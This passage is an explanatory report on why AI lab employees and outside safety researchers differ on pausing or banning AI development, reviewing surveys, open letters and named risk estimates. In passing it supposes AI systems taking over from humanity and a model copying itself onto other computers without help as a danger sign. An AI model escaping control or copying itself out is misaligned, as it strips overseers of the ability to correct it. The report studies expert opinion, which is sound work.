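# Why AI lab staff and outside safety researchers differ on pausing AI development

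## What does "pausing AI" mean, and who counts as an insider or an outsider?

A handful of companies, known in the field as labs, build the most capable AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Many of their employees think AI could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, and so do many researchers who study the dangers of AI at nonprofits and universities. But the two groups tend to disagree about whether AI development should stop, either for a while or until someone can show it is safe.

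People with similar fears about AI have responded to them differently. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and left the industry after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives", according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied that Coxon was right, but kept his job. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI that far outstrips human abilities. Nate Soares, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also fears for human survival and wants every lab to stop. The encyclopedia article *Nate Soares*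 quotes an October 2025 Politico report in which he asks for a global ban.

Some of this may reflect how bad each of them thinks the odds are. Soares argues that nobody could control a superintelligence, whereas Hubinger describes a problem that Anthropic has yet to solve. But differing views of the odds probably don't explain much of the split between Coxon and Hubinger, who worked at the same company and, by Hubinger's account, agree about the danger.

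### Insiders and outsiders

Lab employees do two kinds of work. Capabilities staff make AI systems more powerful. Coxon, for example, worked on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of text. Safety staff, such as Hubinger, try to make the systems safe. The distinction matters because most proposals for a pause would halt capabilities work but let safety work continue. Safety employees can also see their jobs as a way to reduce the danger, which is harder to argue for people whose job is to make the next model more powerful.

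The labs aren't uniform either. According to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026), Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understand them and feel trapped in a race, though this is only his impression of the two companies. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, thinks concern increases with seniority, according to his post in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

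Outside safety researchers study the dangers of advanced AI at a nonprofit, a university or a public body. It is easy to mistake them for academic AI researchers in general, most of whom work on other things and many of whom worry less than lab staff do. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine-learning researcher saw a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similarly severe. The figure rose to 10 percent when the question was about humanity losing control of advanced AI. Plenty of serious researchers go far lower, as The Next Web notes, and some say effectively zero, because they doubt that AI is heading for the leap in ability that the warnings assume. (The survey covered researchers in companies as well as universities, so it is only a rough guide to what professors think.)

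The comparison group can therefore reverse the result. Lab employees may well look more anxious than computer science professors at large, but they look more willing to run the risk than outside safety researchers do. The second contrast is the one that needs explaining.

A person's employer is a usable but rough dividing line between insiders and outsiders, since some people cross it. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined its board shortly after Coxon's resignation while warning that superintelligence without better alignment would mean a permanent loss of control, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Anthropic has also committed to giving outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, ongoing access much like an employee's.

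### From a pause to a ban

"Pausing AI" covers several proposals, which differ in who would stop, when, and for how long.

- *Unilateral pause:* one company stops developing more capable models while its rivals carry on.
- *Coordinated pause:* all the leading companies stop together, by agreement or because governments make them.
- *Conditional pause:* development continues until a stated danger sign appears, for example a model that can copy itself onto other computers without help. It resumes when the developer can show that it has dealt with the risk.
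- *Pacing:* companies or governments deliberately control the speed of development, which need not mean stopping. The term dates from 2026 and figures in the July letter in which more than a thousand lab employees asked for tools to slow automated AI development.
- *Ban:* the law prohibits building superintelligence, usually until someone shows that it is safe. Signers of the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence asked for a prohibition of this sort.

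An objection to one kind of pause often doesn't apply to the others. In a passage quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic has argued that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that is missing. This objection assumes that rivals keep going, so it doesn't apply to a pause that binds them too. A coordinated pause has a different weakness. *We're not ready* argues that a campaign for a full pause might produce only a partial one. Some countries might stop while researchers move to others, or a law might forbid large training runs but leave companies free to improve finished models, find better algorithms and stockpile hardware.

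A conditional pause would not require anyone to give up anything they are doing today, so it should attract wider support. It would also begin later, when safety researchers have more capable models to study. But it relies on the test that triggers it, and if the danger arrives before the test detects it, the pause will come too late.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supports slowing AI development but opposes pausing it now. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress in capabilities, while specifying that pacing does not mean halting training. The plan has one step for Anthropic alone (letting in outside evaluators), one for companies in democratic countries together (common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress), and one for governments, including authoritarian ones. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier,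 Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, a condition that only Anthropic would judge.

Loose wording hides such distinctions. In June 2026 Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" (quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, described the same post as urging an industrywide pause. Wanting the option to pause is a much weaker position than wanting a pause, and a survey that treated them as the same would find agreement where there is little.

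### The letter and the statement of 2023

The argument reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It proposed a coordinated pause that would be public and verifiable and include all key actors. If the labs did not act quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and other AI research could continue.

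Its signers included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the entrepreneur Elon Musk, and research scientists at DeepMind, one of whom, Victoria Krakovna, had co-founded the institute. No lab paused, but support for a pause has always come from inside the labs as well as outside.

For *Why They're Worried*, the MIT students Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signers to ask why they had signed, received 37 replies and interviewed 21 people. Hardly anyone had signed in the hope of getting a six-month pause, and most did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" and signed anyway. The signers wanted to influence particular audiences. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave companies cover for being cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, hoped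 to reach regulators, and others wanted the public's attention. They worried about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs and the concentration of power in a few firms. An exception was the software researcher James Koppel, who held that even a 1 percent chance of wiping out humankind was reason enough not to build anything stronger than GPT-4.

About a quarter of the people the students wrote to replied, and they made a special effort to contact signers at MIT, so the proportions may not hold for the tens of thousands of other signers. (Even the total is uncertain: Struckman and Kupiec give more than 50,000 signatures in under two months, while the institute's own document gives 27,565 on May 5, 2023.) But a small sample is enough to show that some people sign a pause letter without expecting a pause, or even wanting the one it proposes. Signatures are therefore an unreliable measure of support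 for a pause. The institute conceded in *FAQs about FLI's open letter calling for a pause* (2023) that "Not all our signatories agree with us a hundred percent".

On May 30, 2023, another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center wanted to make it easier to voice such fears and to create common knowledge of them, meaning that everyone knows others are worried and knows that the others know it too. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), but Meta's leaders did not.

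The heads of three labs could presumably sign the sentence because it contains no policy. None of the three is among the prominent signers that the Future of Life Institute listed under its own letter, and Amodei has since written that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Within ten weeks, some professors had backed a pause even though they did not fear extinction, and executives who kept building AI had warned of it. Fear of the technology is therefore a poor guide to support for a pause.

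### Four explanations

There are four main possible explanations for why lab staff and outside safety researchers disagree about a pause, and they could all be true at once.

*Reasoned disagreement* means people weigh the evidence and arguments and reach different conclusions. For instance, they may disagree about whether rivals would honor a pause or whether safety research needs access to the strongest models.

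A *selection effect* is a difference that comes from who enters or leaves a group, without anyone changing their mind. When Coxon resigned, Anthropic's employees became, on average, very slightly more comfortable with the race, though no one who stayed had changed their views. Likewise, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban will attract people who already want one.

*Social influence* is change in what people believe, or in what they say, because of the people around them. Social scientists use the term preference falsification for publicly stating a view you don't privately hold because you fear the social consequences of being candid. Axios reported Coxon's claim that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private. *Safety researchers should take a public stance* (2025) makes a stronger claim, that many worried lab employees would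 prefer a ban to the current race, and urges them to say so openly. If that is right, public positions exaggerate the gap between insiders and outsiders. Outsiders may also find it awkward to raise doubts about a ban in an office where everyone supports it.

*Incentives* are rewards and penalties attached to holding or voicing a view, such as company shares, promotion or dismissal. In September 2026 Nolan reported that Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. An employee with shares stands to lose money if development stops. An outside researcher may depend on donors and public attention, and expressing alarm can attract both.

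These explanations predict different things. If selection explains most of the difference, people's views should already differ on the day they are hired. If social influence matters, their views should shift gradually over years in the same office. If incentives matter most, people should talk differently once they have sold their shares or moved to another employer. If the disagreement is reasoned, people should change their views when they see new evidence about AI or about the chances of an agreement.

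### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

Showing what caused a belief does not show that the belief is false. Philosophers call the mistake of assuming it does the genetic fallacy. Axios notes that critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of hyping the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that favors them. Even if the critics are right about the motive, it doesn't change how dangerous superintelligence would be. Similarly, whether a pause would only hand the lead to a rival depends on the rival, even if the employee who says so owns shares. And an outsider whose donors like alarming forecasts may still have made a correct one.

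Causes do affect how much a listener should learn from someone's bare word. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a claim is true, after hearing someone assert it, are

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{asserts it} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{asserts it} \mid \text{false})}$$

If an employee would say "a pause would not work" with 90 percent probability whether or not it is true, the fraction is 1, and a listener who started at 50 percent should stay there. If the employee would say it 90 percent of the time when it is true and 60 percent of the time when it is false, the fraction is 1.5, and the listener should move to 60 percent. Pay or peer pressure can push the fraction toward 1, where the assertion is no evidence for or against the claim. If the employee gives reasons, such as an estimate of how many chips a rival could buy during the pause, a listener can check them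 without trusting the employee.

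## Do lab staff and outside safety researchers estimate the risk differently?

Existing surveys and public estimates suggest that safety staff at the labs and safety researchers outside them are about equally worried. There is much less evidence about capabilities staff. Nobody appears to have published a survey that asks lab staff and outside safety researchers the same question and reports their answers separately, which a fair comparison would require. Individual estimates are hard to compare because *p(doom)*, the field's term for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, has no fixed definition. One person may mean human extinction within ten years and another a permanent loss of human control at any time, yet both will answer with a single percentage.

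### The 2021 survey that recorded employers

*“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) comes closest to a direct comparison. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI. Some worked at OpenAI or DeepMind, and some had recently left OpenAI. Others were at MIRI, at research centers in Oxford and Berkeley, or at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Forty-four people, about 38 percent, replied.

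Both questions were about the chance that the future turns out "drastically less" valuable than it could have been. The median estimate was 20 percent for this happening because humanity did too little technical safety research, and 30 percent for it happening because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The averages were about 10 points higher than both medians, and the answers from people who left comments ranged from 2 to 98 percent.

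Bensinger published the anonymized answers with affiliations and color-coded a chart by employer, but he didn't report an average for each employer. Only 27 people named an employer. Five worked at MIRI, and nobody named DeepMind, so OpenAI is the only lab that certainly appears in the data. One OpenAI safety researcher answered 25 and 30 percent, which is close to the middle of the whole sample.

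Bensinger also tested his 2017 prediction that at least 80 percent of the safety researchers at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and the two university centers would see more than a 10 percent chance that unsolved safety problems would permanently and drastically reduce the value of the future. Of the 19 respondents in this group, 11 (58 percent) gave more than 10 percent on the question closest to his prediction. The group, which included both insiders and outsiders, was therefore less worried than Bensinger, a MIRI employee, had expected, although he thought views might have shifted since 2017.

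Some respondents' comments show that their estimates depended heavily on how they read the question. One person answered 50 percent to the question about AI systems and unintended behavior, but said the answer would be about 15 percent on a narrow reading. Another would have gone from 56 to 38 percent on a literal reading. Shifts of that size could easily hide a difference between employers, especially with so few respondents from each. The survey was also conducted before ChatGPT's release and before most current lab staff joined, so it is mainly of historical interest.

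### Safety researchers and the rest of the field

Later surveys reached more people but no longer separated lab staff from people who worked elsewhere. For example, Field emailed 1,090 people for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and got 111 responses, about 10 percent. Most of those contacted had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a Cambridge fellowship program that also funded the work.

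Despite the title, Field did not ask for a p(doom). Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some of the statements concern AGI, or artificial general intelligence, which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The averages for four of them were:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
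|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers' answers differ clearly from those of the other two groups on every line, while academics and industry staff are never more than 0.3 points apart. In this sample, answers varied much more by specialty than by whether a person worked at a university or a company.

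Probably only seven safety researchers rated the statements, though, since all nine of the group's averages are multiples of one-seventh (1.57 is 11/7, 4.71 is 33/7). The industry averages fit a group of 14. "Industry" here means engineers and researchers at any company, most of whom presumably do not work at a lab.

Field suspects that many skeptics don't know the safety literature. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their overseers, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41 percent of everyone else. The causation could also run the other way, since worried people have more reason to read about the subject. In a small experiment, Field also gave each respondent one of four short passages, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article. None clearly changed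 people's views. Unfamiliarity can't explain a gap between lab safety staff and outside safety researchers, because both groups know this literature and the lab staff write a good deal of it.

A team at University College London reached far more people for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). In June and July 2024, they invited 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers to take a survey. The reported response rate of 7.6 percent matches the 7,595 people who began the survey, but the analysis uses 4,260 responses, or about 4 percent of the invitations. About 77 percent of respondents worked at universities or research organizations, and the rest worked in industry or government.

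The team asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", deliberately avoiding probabilities, and sorted 3,718 written answers by topic. Malicious use was the most common topic, at 11 percent. About 3 percent named existential risk, and 4 percent named alignment and control. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the figure for existential risk was about the same in universities and companies.

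The 3 percent is very weak evidence of a low p(doom), since the question ranks people's worries rather than measuring how likely they think each risk is. Someone who thinks AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone may still worry most about disinformation, because it is already happening.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that their results support the idea that "distance lends enchantment", meaning that the researchers closest to a technology are less certain about it than people one step removed. Their evidence is mostly the variety of opinion among respondents. If the idea held for the labs, the people training the largest models would have the least settled views about them. The survey did not separate lab staff from other researchers, so it can't show this.

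People further from AI development seem less enthusiastic about it. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* reports that 54 percent of the AI researchers surveyed saw more benefits than risks, while 9 percent saw more risks than benefits. In a separate survey of the British public, 28 percent thought the risks were greater. Researchers in companies were more likely than those elsewhere to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks.

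About half of the respondents thought AGI was inevitable. They were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5 percent versus 1 percent), and much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Expecting AI to be very powerful can therefore make someone both more afraid of it and more eager to build it. Most lab employees have bet their careers on that expectation, so they could plausibly hold both attitudes.

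### The safety leaders of February 2026

The best recent estimates from safety specialists come from the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who work on threats to human survival. In February 2026 its organizers asked attendees for "the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 people who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent. The middle half of the answers fell between 14 and 50 percent, and the full range was 5 to 95 percent. Nine of the 59 answered 70 percent or more.

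The sample may well include lab staff, so this estimate may not reflect only outsiders' p(doom). The organizers described the respondents only as leaders and key thinkers in the field, and published neither a response rate nor a breakdown by employer. In the online discussion afterward, one researcher listed five intellectual camps, one of them centered on Anthropic. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five were decently represented at the meeting, but didn't say which.

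Respondents also disagreed about what they were estimating. Some put extinction below 10 percent and assigned most of their probability to disempowerment. One would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still shaped it. The question did not specify AI as the cause, and one respondent was thinking mainly of other routes to extinction, such as nuclear war after civilization collapses.

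A similar question from 2023 allows a rough comparison with AI researchers in general. The question, as quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), was about the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16 percent. The question set no date by which the outcome had to happen, which should have made their answers higher than the summit's, although the summit's question also covered causes other than AI. These differences between the questions are probably too small to explain a fivefold difference in the medians, so the gap between safety specialists and the rest of the field looks real.

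The specialists' expertise didn't necessarily produce this difference. The same paper also reports answers to a version of the 2023 question from the audience at a public event at Harvard University. Their average answer before the event began was 50 percent, compared with 34 percent at the summit. People who choose to attend such an event can be more alarmed than the field's leaders, and surveys of safety specialists also include people who took up the work because they were worried.

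### How much the wording can change

Two expert panels show how much a risk estimate can depend on the definition of a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 272 experts from industry, universities, government and civil society, who answered in three rounds and saw each other's answers between rounds. They estimated the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years for each of 24 types of risk. The average estimate for AI with dangerous capabilities was 21.5 percent, assuming governments and companies carried on as they were.

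By contrast, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 1 percent if AI advances rapidly and 0.08 percent if it advances slowly. But the institute counted only catastrophes that killed more than a tenth of the world's population, roughly 800 million people, while Saeri and colleagues included any that killed more than a million people or caused more than $100 billion in losses.

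Different people answered the two surveys, so some of the difference may come from who they were. The institute's own panel avoids this problem because the same group estimated both kinds of risk. Its median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. For an AI catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity by 2050, the median was 5 percent with rapid progress and 1 percent with slow progress. The estimate was therefore lower by a factor of 12 or more under the stricter definition.

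Neither report splits its risk estimates by employer. The institute could perhaps do so, since 20 of the 76 industry members of its panel worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or the chipmaker Nvidia when the project began. In the panel's first three rounds, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists made similar forecasts about AI progress. Their answers differed significantly in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20. This is mild evidence against the idea that people in industry expect a different future from everyone else. But the questions were about how fast AI would advance and spread, and people who agree about that can still disagree about how likely AI is to kill people.

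### Named insiders and outsiders

Some individuals have publicly given numerical estimates of the risk. Axios collected estimates by Hubinger, Amodei, Musk and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Neel Nanda's estimate appears in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Bengio's 2023 estimate appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), and Daniel Kokotajlo's in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). Field cites the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun as the two extremes.

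| Person | Position | What the number covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Anthropic | AI kills all humans within a decade | over 10% |
| Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind | Human extinction | at least 10% |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |
| Elon Musk | xAI | AI catastrophe | up to 20% |
| Yann LeCun | Meta, at the time | Existential catastrophe | effectively zero |
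| Geoffrey Hinton | Outside the labs | Human extinction | 10–20% |
| Yoshua Bengio | Outside the labs | AI "turns out catastrophic" | 20% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Outside the labs, formerly OpenAI | Existential catastrophe | 70% |
| Roman Yampolskiy | Outside the labs | Existential catastrophe | 99% |

Hubinger's estimate of a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade is the only one with a deadline, which makes it a stronger claim than a 10 percent chance of extinction at any time. Amodei's 25 percent is harder to interpret. He earlier gave a range of 10 to 25 percent for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which could happen without extinction. The highest figure from a lab in the table may well describe a milder event than Hubinger's.

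Most of the estimates on both sides fall between 10 and 25 percent. Within that range, the estimates don't clearly distinguish insiders from outsiders, especially since the numbers are so round. Axios notes that inside a lab, 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Jason Wolfe of OpenAI declined to give a number for literal extinction but thought humanity would be "quite lucky" to avoid the many ways AI could go badly.

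The highest and lowest estimates don't divide neatly by employer either. The lowest in the table is from LeCun, who worked at a lab when he gave it. The two highest are from outsiders, though one of them, Kokotajlo, used to work at a lab.

These people are not a random sample of their groups. Hubinger and Wolfe were reacting to Coxon's resignation, and colleagues who thought the risk was negligible had less reason to comment. Anna Wang, who has worked at both Google DeepMind and Anthropic, called the fear "a common sentiment amongst my peers", which suggests it extends beyond the few who posted. But Wang gave no numbers, and Wang's peers are also a selected group.

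### Converting one estimate into another

Estimates of different events can sometimes be put on the same scale. Buck Shlegeris leads Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control. In an online discussion of the February survey, he put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35 percent. The gap between this outsider's estimate and the "over 10 percent" from Hubinger, an insider, looks large.

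But a takeover is not the same as extinction, since an AI could seize control and leave people alive. Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood, has estimated that if AI takes over, there is about a 25 percent chance that humanity goes extinct as a result. Shlegeris mostly agrees with Greenblatt's analysis, so it is reasonable to combine the two:

$$P(\text{extinction through takeover}) = P(\text{takeover}) \times P(\text{extinction} \mid \text{takeover}) = 0.35 \times 0.25 \approx 0.09$$

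That is about 9 percent, very close to Hubinger's figure. Most of the apparent gap came from comparing different events.

The time spans still differ. Hubinger was talking about everyone dying within the next decade. In the Redwood calculation only the takeover has to happen within ten years, because Greenblatt counts any extinction that follows within 300 years of it. The chance that everyone is dead by 2036 must therefore be somewhat lower than 9 percent on these assumptions. The calculation also leaves out extinction by other routes, such as people using AI to make a biological weapon, which would push the total up. (Greenblatt expects about half of the people now alive to die if AI takes over, so a survey about mass death would get a higher number from the same beliefs.)

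The conversion also works in reverse. If Hubinger accepted Greenblatt's 25 percent, and if extinction could only come through a takeover, then his more than 10 percent chance of extinction would imply a more than 40 percent chance of takeover. That is higher than Shlegeris's 35 percent and also above the median of the February survey, which counted permanent disempowerment too. The implied figure would be lower if Hubinger thinks a takeover is more likely to cause extinction than Greenblatt does, as he may. Still, it would be hard to argue from these numbers that Hubinger, the Anthropic employee, is more optimistic than Shlegeris.

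### What is left of the gap

Lab safety staff and outside safety researchers do not clearly differ in their typical estimates. The evidence is limited to one old survey with few lab respondents and a handful of public statements. With so little data, a modest gap could easily go unnoticed, perhaps a median of 15 percent in one group and 25 percent in the other. A gap as large as the one between safety specialists and other AI researchers would probably be visible.

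Both groups' estimates are also far from those of most other forecasters. According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, users of the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 percent as of March 2026, and AI accounted for about 3 points of that. Hubinger's and Shlegeris's estimates are much closer to each other than to the Metaculus forecast.

The views of capabilities staff are the largest unknown. They may worry much less than safety researchers do, like the industry respondents in Field's survey, or about as much, like the colleagues whom Coxon and Wang describe. Neither kind of evidence is a good guide, because industry surveys mostly reach people who have never worked on a frontier model, and worried employees mostly describe their friends.

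The clearest remaining difference is in the highest estimates. Nine of the 59 people in the February survey put the risk at 70 percent or more, as does Kokotajlo, whereas no current lab employee in the table goes above 25 percent. Some employees may hold such views privately, and others may have left because of them. The case for stopping is fairly simple for someone who puts the risk at 70 percent, so these people could add some support for a pause or a ban among outsiders even if the two groups' typical estimates were identical. But they were only 15 percent of the February sample, so if outsiders and lab staff differed only in this respect, their support for a pause should differ by no more than about 15 percentage points.

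## How much do they differ in support for a pause or a ban?

Lab staff are probably less willing than outside safety researchers to stop AI development now, but nobody has measured the difference well. No one appears to have published a representative survey of lab employees' views on pausing. The evidence consists of one small 2023 survey that compared the two groups, a few surveys that mixed them together or covered other people, and lists of who signed which statement. The 2023 survey covered only a conditional pause, which large majorities of both groups supported.

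### Pausing when a danger appears

A few weeks after the pause letter of March 2023, a team from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, asked 92 experts what labs should do about safety. Fifty-one replied, and the results appear in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023). Twenty-five of the 51 worked at labs, and the team counted Microsoft as a lab. Most of the others came from universities, think tanks or nonprofits.

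Respondents rated 50 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Only one was directly about pausing: labs "should pause the development process if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected". Forty-seven people, or 92 percent, agreed. Lab staff rated it 1.36 on average, while academics and civil-society respondents both averaged 1.91.

The published averages and totals are enough to work out roughly how each group answered. All 22 academics and civil-society respondents in the comparison agreed, as did about 22 of the 25 lab employees. The two people who disagreed both worked at labs. The groups differed more in how strongly they agreed. Of the 22 outsiders, 20 chose "strongly agree", compared with about 15 of the 25 lab employees.

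Schuett and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between sectors on this statement or any other. The gap on pausing is about two and a half times its standard error, which would usually be significant in a survey with one question. But 50 questions will produce some gaps of that size by chance, so the team set a stricter threshold. They also warned that tests on groups this small may miss real differences. Only two of the 50 statements showed a wider gap between lab staff and everyone else, so the result is weak evidence that lab staff were less supportive of pausing.

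Lab staff weren't cooler on safety measures in general. Across all 50 statements they agreed significantly more than the academics and civil-society respondents did. Their answers to four statements about the pace of development were mixed:

| Labs should... | Lab staff | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 1.36 | 1.91 |
| Increase the computing power of their largest training runs only gradually | 1.13 | 1.23 |
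| Not deploy models much more capable than any existing ones | 0.89 | 0.42 |
| Register large training runs with a government body | 0.87 | 1.32 |

Lab staff were also less keen on notifying a government body before deploying a powerful model (0.55 versus 1.23). They may have preferred limits that labs would apply themselves over limits that involved the state. That would matter for a coordinated pause, which governments would probably need to enforce. But none of these differences is significant on its own, so this is only a guess.

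The team chose people for their expertise in AI safety and governance, so the 25 lab employees can't represent capabilities staff. They may not represent the labs evenly either. *New Survey*, the summary by Schuett and colleagues, names the 33 participants who agreed to be listed. Of the 12 lab employees among them, 11 worked at Google DeepMind, one at Anthropic and none at OpenAI. The Google DeepMind employees included Krakovna, who had signed the pause letter.

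The statement was also easy to agree with. It left "sufficiently dangerous" undefined, so people could agree with it whether they expected such capabilities within a year or only after decades. Schuett and colleagues suspect that abstract wording raised agreement throughout the survey. They also invited respondents to propose practices missing from the list. None of the 50 proposals was an immediate pause. The closest were to cap the size of models and to be ready to stop any training run that looked risky.

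This evidence is dated, because the survey took place when GPT-4 was new and many of today's lab employees had not yet joined. The companies' policies have also changed. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Staff may not have agreed with those decisions, but broad support for a practice among a lab's safety experts evidently doesn't guarantee that the lab will follow it.

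### Slowing down

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports on a survey of about 125 alignment researchers for the company AE Studio. More than 60 percent agreed with the statement "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development", though the report elsewhere puts the figure at roughly two-thirds.

Nearly all the respondents found the survey through a post on LessWrong, an online forum where concern about AI is common. AE Studio donated $40 to AI safety organizations for each eligible response. Most respondents were under 30, and only about 40 percent had been involved in the field for two years or more. The sample therefore leans toward newcomers who read LessWrong, and it may overstate or understate support for a pause among established researchers.

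Some respondents worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, and others at outside groups such as Redwood Research and METR. Berg and colleagues did not report the answers by employer. They released the anonymized data, so someone might be able to compare the two groups, although there are probably few lab employees in the sample.

The statement also combines slowing AI progress with halting it, so a researcher who wants to halve its speed and one who wants to stop it could both agree. It doesn't specify who would have to slow down. Respondents generally rejected the idea that researchers should avoid alignment work that might also advance capabilities, so many who favored a slowdown were presumably willing to do, or at least tolerate, research that could speed AI up a little.

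AI researchers as a whole were much less keen to slow down. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 AI Impacts survey of people who had published at six leading AI venues. About 15 percent of those contacted, or 2,778 people, took part. The 5 percent median for extinction or severe disempowerment comes from the same survey.

Grace and colleagues asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents "most optimistic for humanity's future". The answers were:

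| Preferred speed | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

Slightly more respondents wanted faster progress (39 percent) than slower progress (35 percent). Respondents were told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which removes the usual objection to a unilateral pause. Even so, only one in 20 wanted much slower progress.

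In the same survey, 38 percent of respondents still saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, and 70 percent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. Many AI researchers seem to want more safety work without wanting AI itself to slow down.

The 60 percent in AE Studio's survey and the 5 percent in AI Impacts' survey who wanted much slower progress differ partly because the questions were different. AE Studio asked whether people supported a policy, while AI Impacts asked them to pick the best of five speeds and didn't offer a complete stop. But wording alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap, and alignment specialists probably support slowing down far more than other AI researchers. Neither survey shows whether specialists at labs support it less than specialists at nonprofits.

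Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, ran it again in 2024, and the newer figures may eventually help show how much the two groups differ. In October 2025 she still described the results as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, and as of May 2026 the AI Impacts blog listed no post reporting them.

### Who signed the 2025 statement

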